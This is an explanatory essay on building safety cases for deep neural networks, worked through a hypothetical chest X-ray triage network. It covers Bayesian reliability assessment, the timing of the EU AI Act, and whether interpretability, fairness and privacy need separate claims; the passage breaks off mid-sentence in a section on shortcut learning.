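# Interpretability, fairness and privacy in the safety case for a deep neural network

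## The reliability claim at the centre of the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It is one kind of assurance case, the general term for such an argument about any property, such as security or reliability. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control call for safety cases, according to Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025).

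Deep neural networks fit awkwardly into this tradition because they learn their behaviour from examples, rather than following rules that someone has written down. An engineer can trace a requirement for ordinary software to the code that meets it, but for a network can point only to the training set, which covers the problem incompletely. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) responded in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* by building the safety case around the probability that the network gets an input wrong in a way that could hurt someone, and how sure an assessor can be that this probability is small enough. They also named three properties whose risks do not come directly from a wrong output: interpretability (whether people can understand why the network decided as it did), fairness and privacy. They sketched these three briefly and devoted most of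 the paper to the probability.

Suppose a hospital uses a network that reads chest X-rays and sends each scan to an urgent or a routine queue. Radiologists read urgent scans within the hour and routine ones within a few days. The dangerous failure is sending an urgent scan to the routine queue, where a collapsed lung might go unseen for days. The hospital requires that this happen on at most 1 scan in 1,000.

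### The argument as a diagram

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standardised diagram language. A goal in GSN is a claim, and a strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. Engineers keep breaking goals down until a piece of evidence, called a solution, can support each one directly. Context elements define the setting in which a claim holds, and the diagram shows assumptions explicitly so that reviewers can challenge them. A small diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the author has stated the claim but not yet argued for it.

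The top goal in Zhao and colleagues' diagram, G1, is that the network is sufficiently safe. Their strategy for supporting it is to show that every safety-related property holds. G2 is the goal for reliability, expressed as a bound on the probability of a dangerous failure. G3 covers all the other properties and is undeveloped. They attribute this to lack of space and suggest adapting the statistics they use for G2 to the other properties. But G1 follows only from G2 and G3 together, so even a flawless argument for G2 leaves G1 unsupported.

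G1 may also not be the right claim to put at the top. Paterson and colleagues insist that a safety claim is different from a claim about reliability or performance, because safety depends on the system around the network, the environment and the hazards present. For example, the X-ray network is far less dangerous in a hospital where somebody clears the routine queue every afternoon. Zhao, the framework's lead author, has since taken a similar view in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), where he calls safety a property of the whole system and considers it misleading to look for it in the network alone.

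The 2020 framework partly accounts for the surrounding system, because the bound in G2 is supposed to be derived from a system-level target. Most safety-critical systems have some kind of backup, and a good backup lets the network's own target be looser, though it is hard to say by how much. If the network and a second reader each miss 1 urgent scan in 100, both will miss the same scan 1 time in 10,000 only if they fail independently. Hard inputs tend to make both fail. A tired radiologist may well miss the same faint collapsed lung that the network misses. Zhao and colleagues list dividing a system-level target among dependent channels as an open problem.

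### From misclassification to probability of failure on demand

A classifier network takes an input, which for an X-ray is a long list of pixel values, computes a probability for each possible label, and outputs the label with the highest probability. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until the outputs mostly match the known labels on a set of examples. The hospital cares about how the network performs on scans that were not among those examples.

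That depends on which scans arrive. Reliability engineers describe the arrivals with an operational profile, the probability with which each possible input occurs in real use. For the hospital, the profile reflects who the patients are, which machines take the pictures, and what share of scans come from the emergency department. Zhao and colleagues combine the network's mistakes with the profile in a quantity called the generalisation error:

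G = Σₓ 1[f_N(x) ≠ f(x)] × Op(x)

Here f(x) is the correct label for input x, f_N(x) is the label the network gives, and Op(x) is the operational profile, which gives how often x turns up. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they agree. The sum therefore adds up Op(x) over every possible scan that the network gets wrong, which gives the chance that it mislabels the next scan.

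For a system that runs continuously, such as flight control software, safety engineers measure reliability as a failure rate per unit of time. For a system that acts only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, they use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which the safety standard IEC 61508 defines as the expected probability that the system fails on a random demand. If each image counts as a demand, and demands arrive according to the operational profile, the network's generalisation error equals its pfd. People who assess neural networks can therefore use decades of statistical work on nuclear protection systems.

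As written, the formula counts every mistake equally, but Zhao and colleagues say they mean misclassifications that affect safety. A routine scan in the urgent queue wastes a radiologist's time but is hardly dangerous, so for the X-ray network the pfd should count only urgent scans that land in the routine queue.

The pfd depends on both the network and the profile of scans at the hospital. Suppose 5 percent of scans are urgent. A pfd of 1 in 1,000 then allows the network to miss 1 urgent scan in 50. Now suppose a bad winter doubles the urgent share to 10 percent. The network still misses 1 urgent scan in 50, but its pfd rises to 2 in 1,000 and it fails the requirement, although the software has not changed.

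### Confidence before the first patient

The safety case has to deal with two kinds of uncertainty. The pfd describes chance in the world, so even an assessor who knew it exactly could not predict which scan would go wrong. Nobody does know it exactly, and confidence describes how sure the assessor is about its value. A statement such as "90 percent confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000" includes both.

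Some of that confidence comes from the way developers built the network. Zhao and colleagues split the generalisation error into three parts:

- The Bayes error is the part that no classifier could remove, because the labels themselves are uncertain. Two radiologists may disagree about whether a scan is urgent.
- The approximation error is the gap between that floor and the best network that the chosen architecture could produce.
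- The estimation error is the gap between that best network and the one that training actually delivered.

Work on the dataset affects the Bayes error, the choice of architecture affects the approximation error, and training affects the estimation error. But the paper acknowledges that quantifying most of these links is an open challenge.

They do work through one link, robustness verification. A network is robust around an input x if no small change to x alters its output, and for some networks a verification tool can prove this for every point within a given distance of x. If all possible inputs are represented as points on a line, each verified input sits in the middle of a stretch where the tool has proved that the output doesn't change. Let ε be the fraction of the line that no stretch covers. If every point is equally likely to occur, and the network is right throughout the covered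 stretches, then the next input falls outside them with probability ε and the generalisation error is at most ε. An assessor will have doubts about this, since the tool may have a bug or a neighbour of x may need a different label from x. The assessor expresses such doubts as a probability, 1 − θ, and can then state with confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε, which a Bayesian calculation can use.

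The sketch has two weaknesses. First, robustness means only that the output does not change, so a robust output can still be wrong. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything, which is perfectly robust but useless. They therefore count robustness only where the label is also correct, a property known as astuteness. Second, a line is easy to cover with verified stretches, but the number of small regions needed to cover a space of images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nearly all of the space of X-ray images would be left uncovered.

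There is also no established method for choosing θ. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, suggests starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and finding the fraction that turned out to be as good as the checks implied. The assessor would then lower that fraction to be cautious. This is sensible for a simple safety subsystem of a type with a long record. For neural networks, someone would first have to collect the record, and the 2020 framework mentions a repository of comparable networks as something an assessor would need.

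### What a run without failures adds

Once the network is in use, its record can raise or lower the initial confidence. The standard Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over every value the pfd might take, and updates it on the observations. But an assessor who can defend one statement about the pfd rarely has grounds for a complete distribution, and choosing one for convenience adds assumptions that no evidence supports. These assumptions would hardly matter if there were many failures to learn from, because the data would outweigh the prior. Because safety-critical systems seldom or never fail during testing, however, the assumptions still affect the result.

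With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor does not have to choose a single prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with it, and reports the worst result.

Let X be the unknown pfd of the X-ray network. The assessor states only that X is at most ε with probability θ. (This ε is unrelated to the ε used in the privacy literature.) The requirement is a looser bound p, larger than ε. Suppose the network then handles n scans without a dangerous failure. If its true pfd were x, the probability of this would be (1 − x)ⁿ. The remaining question is which prior makes this record least convincing.

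Start with the favourable share of the probability, θ, which may sit anywhere from 0 to ε. A network with a tiny pfd would be very likely to produce a clean run, so probability placed near 0 would gain a lot from one. The pessimist puts all of θ at ε, where it gains least. The remaining 1 − θ may sit anywhere above ε. Between ε and p it would still count as meeting the requirement, so the pessimist puts it above p, and only just above, because a network that barely fails the requirement has the best chance of any bad network of getting through n scans unnoticed. Bayes' theorem then gives the worst-case confidence that X is at most p:

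θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the failure-free case of a theorem in the vehicle study by Zhao and colleagues, which also covers runs with failures in them.

Suppose the hospital's assessor is 90 percent confident, before deployment, that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000. Then θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001. If p = 0.001, then after 3,000 scans without a dangerous failure, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.741 and (1 − p)ⁿ is about 0.050. The numerator is 0.9 × 0.741, or 0.667. The denominator adds 0.1 × 0.050, or 0.005, to this, so the ratio is about 0.993.

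The assessor began with odds of 9 to 1 that the requirement was met and ended with odds of about 134 to 1. Every 770 or so clean scans double the odds, whatever the starting point. An assessor who began at even odds would have reached a probability of only 0.937 after the same 3,000 scans, and would need about 5,400 to reach 134 to 1.

The confidence depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats all values of the pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives a confidence of 0.950 after the same run of 3,000 clean scans, lower than the supposedly conservative 0.993. This is because θ = 0.9 means a prior probability of 0.9 that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000, while the uniform prior makes that probability just 1 in 10,000. With θ set to 1 in 10,000, the CBI formula gives a confidence of about 0.0015 after the same run. CBI protects an assessor from prior beliefs they did not mean to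 hold, but not from a θ that is too high.

Even when the stated beliefs are the same, a conservative assessment can need many more failure-free demands. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, examined a different claim, that software has a probability of about 0.99 of handling its next 46 demands without failure. A uniform prior supports the claim after 4,602 failure-free demands. Their CBI calculations kept only three probabilities from that prior and needed between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the dividing lines fell. They also stress that conservatism is relative to the claim, because the worst prior for predicting the next 46 demands differs from the worst prior for bounding the pfd.

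Failures greatly weaken the reliability claim under any of these methods, and under CBI they can reduce confidence to zero. Suppose the X-ray network misroutes one urgent scan among the 3,000. If the assessor has allowed that the pfd might be exactly zero, the worst-case confidence drops to zero, because the worst-case prior can place all the favourable probability on a flawless network, which the failure has ruled out. If the assessor instead assumes a pfd of at least 1 in 100,000, on the grounds that no real network does better, the confidence is about 0.64, well below the initial 0.9.

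The hospital's target is modest by the standards of the field. It matches the one for the software-based primary protection subsystem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where a hardwired backup had the stricter target of 1 in 10,000. Testing can also show whether the hospital meets its target, but it cannot do so for the targets for autonomous vehicles, where the vehicle study considers 1 fatal event in ten billion miles. Because the hospital's target is modest, a hospital that takes 200 scans a day and only just meets it would send an urgent scan to the wrong queue about every five days.

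### What the calculation takes for granted

The figure of 0.993 depends on the assumptions that the scans are independent trials, the network stays fixed, the operational profile does not change, and somebody notices the failures. Zhao and colleagues included a separate goal in their diagram for checking the statistical model's assumptions. They believed that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but said this needed further study.

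*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two unknowns: the probability of failure on demand (pfd), and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. When the two are equal, the trials are independent. When the second is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. The assessor does not have to decide which case holds, and can instead assign, say, a 5 percent probability to clustering. With that doubt, worst-case confidence in the software's reliability rises with the first failure-free tests, peaks, and then falls towards zero as more of them accumulate.

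More failure-free tests can eventually lower confidence in the network. In the extreme case, the first outcome determines all the others, so a network with a pfd just above 1 in 1,000 would have a 99.9 percent chance of passing every test, whether there were ten tests or ten million. A network with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and independent failures would almost certainly have failed at least once in 100,000 scans. A very long run without failures therefore begins to suggest a problem with the test more than a good network. The table gives the worst-case confidence for the X-ray network, with and without a 5 percent suspicion of clustering.

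| Clean scans | Independence certain | 5 percent suspicion of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.923 |
| 3,000 | 0.993 | 0.927 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.869 |
| 30,000 | above 0.999 | 0.473 |

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that if the assessor has real grounds for thinking the software may contain no faults, failure-free tests can no longer lower confidence, which instead rises to a limit below 1 and stays there. A nuclear protection system may be simple enough to provide such grounds. Salako and Zhao do not expect the machine-learned software in autonomous vehicles to do so, and it is hard to see why an X-ray network would be different.

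In the hospital, clustering could appear as a misleadingly clean run, for which Salako and Zhao name two ordinary causes. The tests may be unrepresentatively easy, as they would be if the trial fell in a quiet month with few borderline cases, or the means of spotting failures may be faulty. The second cause is a serious worry for the X-ray network, because a misrouted urgent scan comes to light only when a radiologist reaches it in the routine queue or the patient comes back worse. If neither happens, the scan is recorded as a success, so a record of 3,000 scans without a dangerous failure shows only that nobody noticed one.

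Research has addressed unnoticed failures less than dependence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends CBI to treat false alarms and misses separately. It shows that a log which records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A hospital has such a log if it records that the network was wrong but not whether the error was a false alarm or a miss. The model still assumes that the correct labels are known, and the paper states that the model does not cover uncertainty about them.

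A network that a vendor has retrained to fix a failure is easier to handle. Salako and Muhammad recount an older result by Littlewood and Wright that the cautious course is to keep the failure in the tally and assume the fix changed nothing, rather than start counting again from zero. Where there is good reason to think the new version is no worse than the old, the vehicle study by Zhao and colleagues offers a less conservative treatment. It replaces the single unknown pfd with two, one before the change and one after, so that partial knowledge of how they relate lets the old record count towards the new version. More recent work has extended this approach for evolving vehicles.

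The same two unknowns can represent a change in the operational profile caused by moving the network to a new environment. For example, a hospital that buys the network because of its record at another hospital would have to argue that its own patients are no harder for the network than the other hospital's. Slow drift is harder to represent this way because no single date separates the old profile from the new one. Zhao and colleagues call changes to the profile a major challenge for every argument from field experience. They cite a conservative method by Bishop and Povyakalo for cases where the test and operational profiles differ, and expect that CBI could incorporate it.

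### Building reliability up from small regions

Dong and colleagues turned the line with its verified stretches into a working method. Their measure, the probability of misclassification per random input, is another name for the pfd. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate how likely an input is to fall in each cell and how often the network errs on inputs from that cell. The first set of estimates makes up the operational profile. They then multiply the two figures for each cell, add up the products, and carry the statistical uncertainty through to the total.

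On a toy problem with points in a square and 62,500 cells, the method estimated the misclassification probability at 0.0049, while a plain average over the cells gave 0.0030. The estimates differ because the profile places many of the points near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes its mistakes. For images, there are too many cells to visit, so the method compresses each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimates the profile in that smaller space, and tests only a sample of regions.

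The method rests on seven numbered assumptions, some of which would be hard to accept for the X-ray network. One is that the dataset reflects the operational profile. The paper acknowledges that this is often false because developers like to train on balanced data. A training set in which half the scans are urgent does not represent a hospital where 5 percent are. Another assumption is that the network's own majority answer is the correct label in cells that contain no labelled data. This works if the network is usually right in that cell, but if it is consistently wrong there, the method counts its wrong answers as correct.

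The paper also discusses where a target such as 1 in 1,000 might come from. It lists the ways the whole system could cause harm and traces each one back through a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure) to work out how reliable the network has to be. It tests this method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. The paper proposes basing the tolerable risk at the top of the tree on the performance of the human divers and remote operators who do the job now, but historical figures on that performance were lacking, so it urges the industry to start collecting them. Zhao said in 2025 that finding a rigorous way to get from evidence about a network to a claim about a system was still an open research question.

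## Harms that can occur without a misclassification

If the X-ray network never sent an urgent scan to the routine queue, its pfd would be zero and it would easily meet the reliability goal, G2. G3, the goal for all the other properties, would still have no argument to support it. That gap matters if a network that makes no mistakes can still harm someone, which depends on what counts as harm.

### What counts as harm

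Safety engineers mostly define harm narrowly. IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, defines harm almost identically, though its 2019 edition dropped the word "physical". A hospital working from either standard would count an untreated collapsed lung as harm, but would struggle to count the leak of a patient's diagnosis.

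Other engineers start from losses. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, Nancy Leveson and John Thomas let a system's stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable. Their examples include death and injury, but also a failed mission, a damaged reputation and a leak of sensitive information. Under this approach, the hospital, its patients and its regulator must list the harms themselves, and include loss of privacy if they find it unacceptable.

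In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney, a machine learning researcher at IBM, defines safety as reducing both the risk of harm and the uncertainty about that risk. He counts an unwanted outcome as harm only if it is severe enough to pass some threshold. A poor film recommendation would fall below any sensible threshold, while a wrongly refused loan might pass it even though nobody is injured. Discrimination and disclosure of private data can therefore be safety matters if they are serious enough. He treats interpretability instead as a way to design out hazards, because people who can understand a model can spot and remove the parts that rely on quirks of the training data.

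Computer engineers also have an older vocabulary that distinguishes these ideas. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define reliability as continuity of correct service, safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and confidentiality as the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information. They place reliability and safety under dependability, and confidentiality under security. A network that crashed twice a day would be unreliable but fairly safe if each crash sent every waiting scan straight to a radiologist.

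Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic only if its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or too grave to compare with it. Missing a collapsed lung would qualify, but many privacy breaches would not. Their attributes of dependability and security do not include fairness or interpretability. The closest concept they mention is usability, which they say affects dependability but leave outside the paper's scope. They also reported no consensus yet on how to measure dependability and security.

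### What European law covers, and from when

The stated aim of the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the EU's Charter, those rights include non-discrimination, respect for private life and the protection of personal data. The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, those duties address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A bound on the pfd provides evidence about accuracy but little about the other problems.

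A system can be high-risk because it is used in an area such as hiring or credit scoring, or because of product law. The X-ray network would probably take the product route, as a medical device that an outside body must assess. The same route covers a "safety component" of a regulated product. The 2026 amendment narrowed that term to components meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience or service efficiency no longer counts. Queue-sorting software would still count if a malfunction would endanger health, even if the vendor described its purpose as efficiency.

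A network in a product counts as high-risk under the Act only if it poses a danger to health or safety, but its developer must then also deal with bias and transparency.

These duties do not apply yet. The amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems classed by use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product law, so they will apply to the X-ray network from August 2028. A model already on the market by then is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly.

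The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a developer who follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. A vendor who wants to show that an X-ray network is transparent enough therefore has no complete set of harmonised standards to follow.

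Medical devices might still leave the Act's full scope. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), on medical devices, would also change the Act's list of product laws. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains in *Healthcare and Life Sciences* that the Commission wanted to move devices to a part of the list where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission would still have to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed device rules. Parliament and Council declined to move devices in the 2026 amendment.

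The device proposal was still pending in early December 2026, and Parliament was due to vote on it that month, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). In September, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, had warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could still take devices out of the Act. Its members earn money from product assessments, so it has an interest in the outcome.

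### Three networks that make no mistakes

Each of the following versions of the X-ray network agrees with the hospital's reference label on every scan, so its pfd measured against those labels is zero.

The first network assigns each scan to a queue, but clinicians cannot find out what in the image led to the choice. It marks one scan urgent because of a thin rim of air at the top of the left lung, an early sign of collapse. The radiologist opens the scan within the hour and sees a large scar lower down. She finds the same scar on the patient's old films, concludes that it triggered the urgent label, and sends the patient home. The network chose the right queue, but the patient's collapsing lung goes untreated. Marking the area of the image that led to the network's choice might have prevented this.

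This is the weakest of the three cases, because the harm depends on a human mistake. A more careful radiologist would have found the air without help. The case still shows that a correct output can be of little use to the person who receives it. The hospital also cannot know that its network is perfect. Staff who have no way to question a decision must either obey it or ignore it, and sooner or later someone will ignore a correct one.

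The second network learned from biased records. Its developers labelled a training scan as urgent if staff had rushed the patient to treatment. Suppose staff had rushed every man who needed urgent treatment, but only four in five of the women who did. The scan file records the patient's sex, and the network reproduces this pattern exactly. One in five women with an urgent condition now waits for days in the routine queue. The hospital's test labels come from the same records, so the test finds no errors.

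The third network can be used to find out whose scans it was trained on. It reports a probability with each queue, and this tends to be slightly more extreme for scans that were in its training data. An insurer who already has a copy of someone's X-ray submits it, gets back 0.9999 where similar scans get about 0.97, and infers that the scan was in the training set. Researchers call this membership inference. If the developers collected their scans at a tuberculosis clinic, the insurer has learned something about that person's medical history, even though the network sent every scan to the correct queue. The person harmed may never have visited the hospital that uses the network, so a review of the hospital's own patients could miss them.

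### The argument for separate claims

The case for giving these harms their own place in the argument has three premises.

1. A safety case has to address every kind of harm that its definition of safety covers and that the system could plausibly cause.
2. A network with a pfd of zero could plausibly cause some of those harms.
3. Evidence that the pfd is low gives no assurance about harms that can occur when the pfd is zero.

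It follows that a safety case needs at least one further claim, with evidence of its own, for the harms that the pfd misses.

Few safety engineers would dispute the first premise, since a safety case that could omit a known hazard would be of little use. The third premise holds because a harm that involves no wrong label does not increase the pfd. An assessor who hopes that careful developers produce networks that are both accurate and private would need separate evidence for this.

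The argument rests mainly on the second premise, which depends on the definition of harm. If harm means stakeholder losses, all three networks support the premise. Under the IEC 61508 definition, only the first two can, because only they leave someone with an untreated lung.

The conclusion does not require the further claims to be probabilities, or the same method to support all of them. A hospital might support one with a statistical bound and another with a rule about who may query the network. Zhao and colleagues allow new properties to be added to their list as requirements emerge, for example from ethics.

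### Whether these are safety matters at all

A safety engineer could accept all this and still argue that fairness and privacy are real concerns but someone else's responsibility, since hospitals already have lawyers, ethics committees and data protection officers. The term "safety" is useful partly because it is limited to risks that a team may not trade away for convenience or cost. If it covered every harm a network can cause, a developer could use a gain in privacy to justify a few more missed lungs, and the safety case's top claim would become too vague to check.

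That is a good argument about the third network. Someone whose link to a tuberculosis clinic is revealed has been wronged, but not injured in the sense of IEC 61508. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a loss of confidentiality, which they separate from safety. The hospital could reasonably argue for privacy in a different assurance case, with its own top claim and reviewers.

The argument fails for the second network. A woman whose collapsed lung goes untreated for days has suffered an injury that the narrow definition covers, even though discrimination explains why it happened to her. The amended AI Act reflects this overlap between discrimination and safety by letting developers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find biases "likely to affect the health and safety of persons" as well as biases that lead to unlawful discrimination.

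Any harm the first network causes is also physical. The narrow definition does not cover the patient's interest in knowing why the hospital put them in one queue and not another, which they would have even if nobody ever came to harm.

Much of this dispute is about which document a claim goes in. Moving privacy out of the safety case makes the safety case tidier, but someone still has to show, with the same evidence, that the network protects privacy.

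### Whether everything reduces to reliability

A more technical objection is that the three networks look perfect only because somebody defined failure badly. The best support for this comes from the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, in which a system fails when it does not do what it is intended to do, even if it meets its written specification. If an output matches the specification but is unacceptable to users, the specification was at fault. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

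This is largely right about the second network, which is meant to find patients who need urgent care. The historical labels were a poor proxy for that need. Suppose radiologists relabel the test scans by clinical need and find that 5 percent are urgent, half of them from women. The network misses a fifth of the urgent scans from women, or 5 in every 1,000 scans overall, which is five times the hospital's limit. It was already missing these scans, but the pfd counts them as failures only after the relabelling.

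Better labels solve only part of the problem. If the vendor retrained the network until it just met the limit of 1 dangerous failure in 1,000 scans, every remaining failure could still involve a woman. The network would then miss 1 urgent scan in 25 from women and none from men. Its pfd would be the same as that of a network that missed 1 in 50 from both groups, because the pfd combines failures across all patients.

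The redefinition is harder for the third network. If the hospital counts any response that reveals someone's presence in the training data as a failure, then whether a response is a failure depends on who receives it and what they already know. A radiologist learns nothing about the training set from the probability 0.9999, while the insurer, who has compared it with the results for similar scans, learns a good deal. The chance of such a failure therefore depends on the observer's skill and persistence as well as on the network and the patients.

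Even where the redefinition works, combining everything into one number loses information that an assessor needs. Avižienis and colleagues grade the severity of safety failures by whether lives are in danger, and of confidentiality failures by the type of information disclosed. If the hospital had only a combined bound of 1 in 1,000 on missed lungs, unhelpful explanations and privacy leaks, it would not know how many missed lungs to expect. To make the number useful, the assessor would have to split it up again and support each part separately.

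### The extension proposal

Splitting it up is more or less what Zhao and colleagues propose. Each property gets its own probability, and the method they use for the pfd then applies to each in turn. The assessor

- defines a probability that fits the property's definition,
- obtains partial prior knowledge about that probability from the work done during development, and
- updates it by statistical inference on data collected while the network is in use.

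They work this out furthest for interpretability. Let expl(f_N, x) be an explanation of the network's decision on input x, meaning a simpler representation of x that carries the information a user needs to understand the decision. For an X-ray it might be a map of the pixels that mattered. Their measure is

I = Σₓ [f(x) ⇔ expl(f_N, x)] × Op(x)

The term in square brackets equals 1 when the explanation is consistent with a human's explanation of the correct label, and 0 otherwise. The formula has the same form as the generalisation error, but it tests the explanation instead of the label. Because the formula counts successes, a requirement would set a minimum for I, and 1 − I would take the place of the pfd.

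The prior comes from robustness verification, as it did for reliability. A tool checks whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly, and the share of the input space that passes serves as a bound on I. The assessor then decides how much confidence to place in that bound and updates it with runtime data.

Their proposal for interpretability is an outline with one equation, but they define fairness and privacy only in words. Fairness requires predictions to be unbiased with respect to protected features, such as race and gender in a loan decision. Privacy requires that an observer who cannot see the training data be unable to work out whether a given sample was in it. They point to training methods that pursue differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of training, but do not explain how such a method would supply a prior.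 They conjecture that their approach extends to both properties, writing that they "believe the general methodology suggested here still works."

### Four conditions the proposal needs

Zhao and colleagues extend their method without revisiting the assumptions that CBI needed for reliability: independent yes-or-no trials, a constant operational profile and a fixed network. The calculation uses (1 − x)ⁿ, the probability that n inputs pass without the unwanted event when each has probability x of producing it. That expression applies to a new property only if the property meets four conditions. Good evidence, such as a proof or an experiment with radiologists, may still support a property that fails one of them, but the assessor cannot get that evidence by counting scans that pass without the unwanted event.

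1. **Every input gives a yes or a no.** The expression multiplies n factors together, one for each scan, and each factor is the chance that one scan passes. Someone must therefore be able to look at a single scan and decide whether the event occurred. "The network missed this urgent scan" is true or false of one scan. "The network misses urgent scans more often in women" is a statement about many scans, and no single one can make it true.

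2. **Someone can observe the event.** A scan counts towards n only if an event on it would have come to light. Suppose the hospital notices each event with probability d, and never raises a false alarm. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − dx)ⁿ. With the figures used earlier for the X-ray network (90 percent initial confidence that x is at most 1 in 10,000, a limit of 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 clean scans), perfect observation raises the worst-case confidence to 0.993. If the hospital notices one event in ten, confidence reaches only 0.922. If it notices none, confidence stays at 0.9 however long the record grows.

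3. **Inputs come from ordinary use.** The probability x is an average over the operational profile, so rare inputs hardly affect it. An opponent does not choose inputs according to the profile. Suppose only 1 scan in 10 million triggers some unwanted behaviour. A hospital that takes 200 scans a day would wait about 137 years, on average, to meet one, and its clean record in the meantime would be perfectly genuine. An attacker who worked out what such a scan looks like could submit it this afternoon, and again tomorrow. Avižienis and colleagues list intruders separately from users when they describe a system's environment, and a record of ordinary patients describes only the users.

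4. **The property belongs to the finished network.** A long record is informative because the same unknown x lies behind every scan in it. Some guarantees describe a training procedure instead, and concern the whole range of networks it might have produced. The hospital has one of those networks. Running it 3,000 times gives 3,000 observations of that network, but still only one draw from the procedure. Other properties depend partly on people. If an explanation helps one radiologist and confuses another, a change of staff changes x even though nobody has touched the network.

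## Interpretability as a probability: how often explanations are right

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring interpretability by I, the probability that the network's explanation of a randomly drawn scan agrees with the explanation a human would give for the correct label. The usefulness of this number depends a good deal on what the explanation consists of.

### How software explains one decision

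For an image classifier, the explanation is usually a feature-attribution map, which is a heatmap laid over the picture. Brighter areas of the heatmap contributed more to the output. Nobody can read these contributions directly from a network's millions of internal numbers, so each method estimates them in its own way. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the people behind the 2020 framework, sorts the common methods into two families.

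Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest version multiplies that figure by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the figure over a series of images that fade from a blank to the real scan, which smooths out jumps. Grad-CAM works on a layer deep in the network, where the scan has shrunk to a coarse grid, and highlights the squares that raised the score for the chosen label.

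Perturbation methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME cuts the picture into segments, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear formula to the resulting outputs. SHAP adds features to a baseline picture in different orders and credits each feature with the change in output it causes.

### What counts as agreement

The idea of judging explanations by human opinion goes back to Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. In their definition, people give each possible explanation of an input a score between 0 and 1, and an explanation is valid if its score is close enough to 1. They admit that this human ranking is hard to approximate.

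The 2020 measure needs a yes or a no for each scan, so someone has to choose a cut-off. An explanation might count as right if the brightest point of the map falls inside the area a radiologist would outline, or if the map covers at least half of that area. The same network would get a different value of I under each rule.

Routine scans are hard to score under any such rule, because a radiologist calls a scan routine when nothing is wrong anywhere, and no highlighted area matches that reason. If 95 percent of scans are routine, I is at least 0.95 when the assessor accepts any map on them, even if every explanation of an urgent scan is wrong, and at most 0.05 when the assessor accepts none. The sensible fix is to compute I over urgent scans only.

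The measure also compares the map with a human's explanation of the correct label, whatever label the network gave. Suppose the network sends a collapsed lung to the routine queue, but its map highlights the rim of air. The measure would count the map as a success even though the network made a dangerous mistake.

### Shortcuts on the film

The harder cases involve shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on films from Indiana. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai films had a pneumonia label, against about 1 percent at the other two sites, so a network could do well by recognising which hospital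 a film came from.

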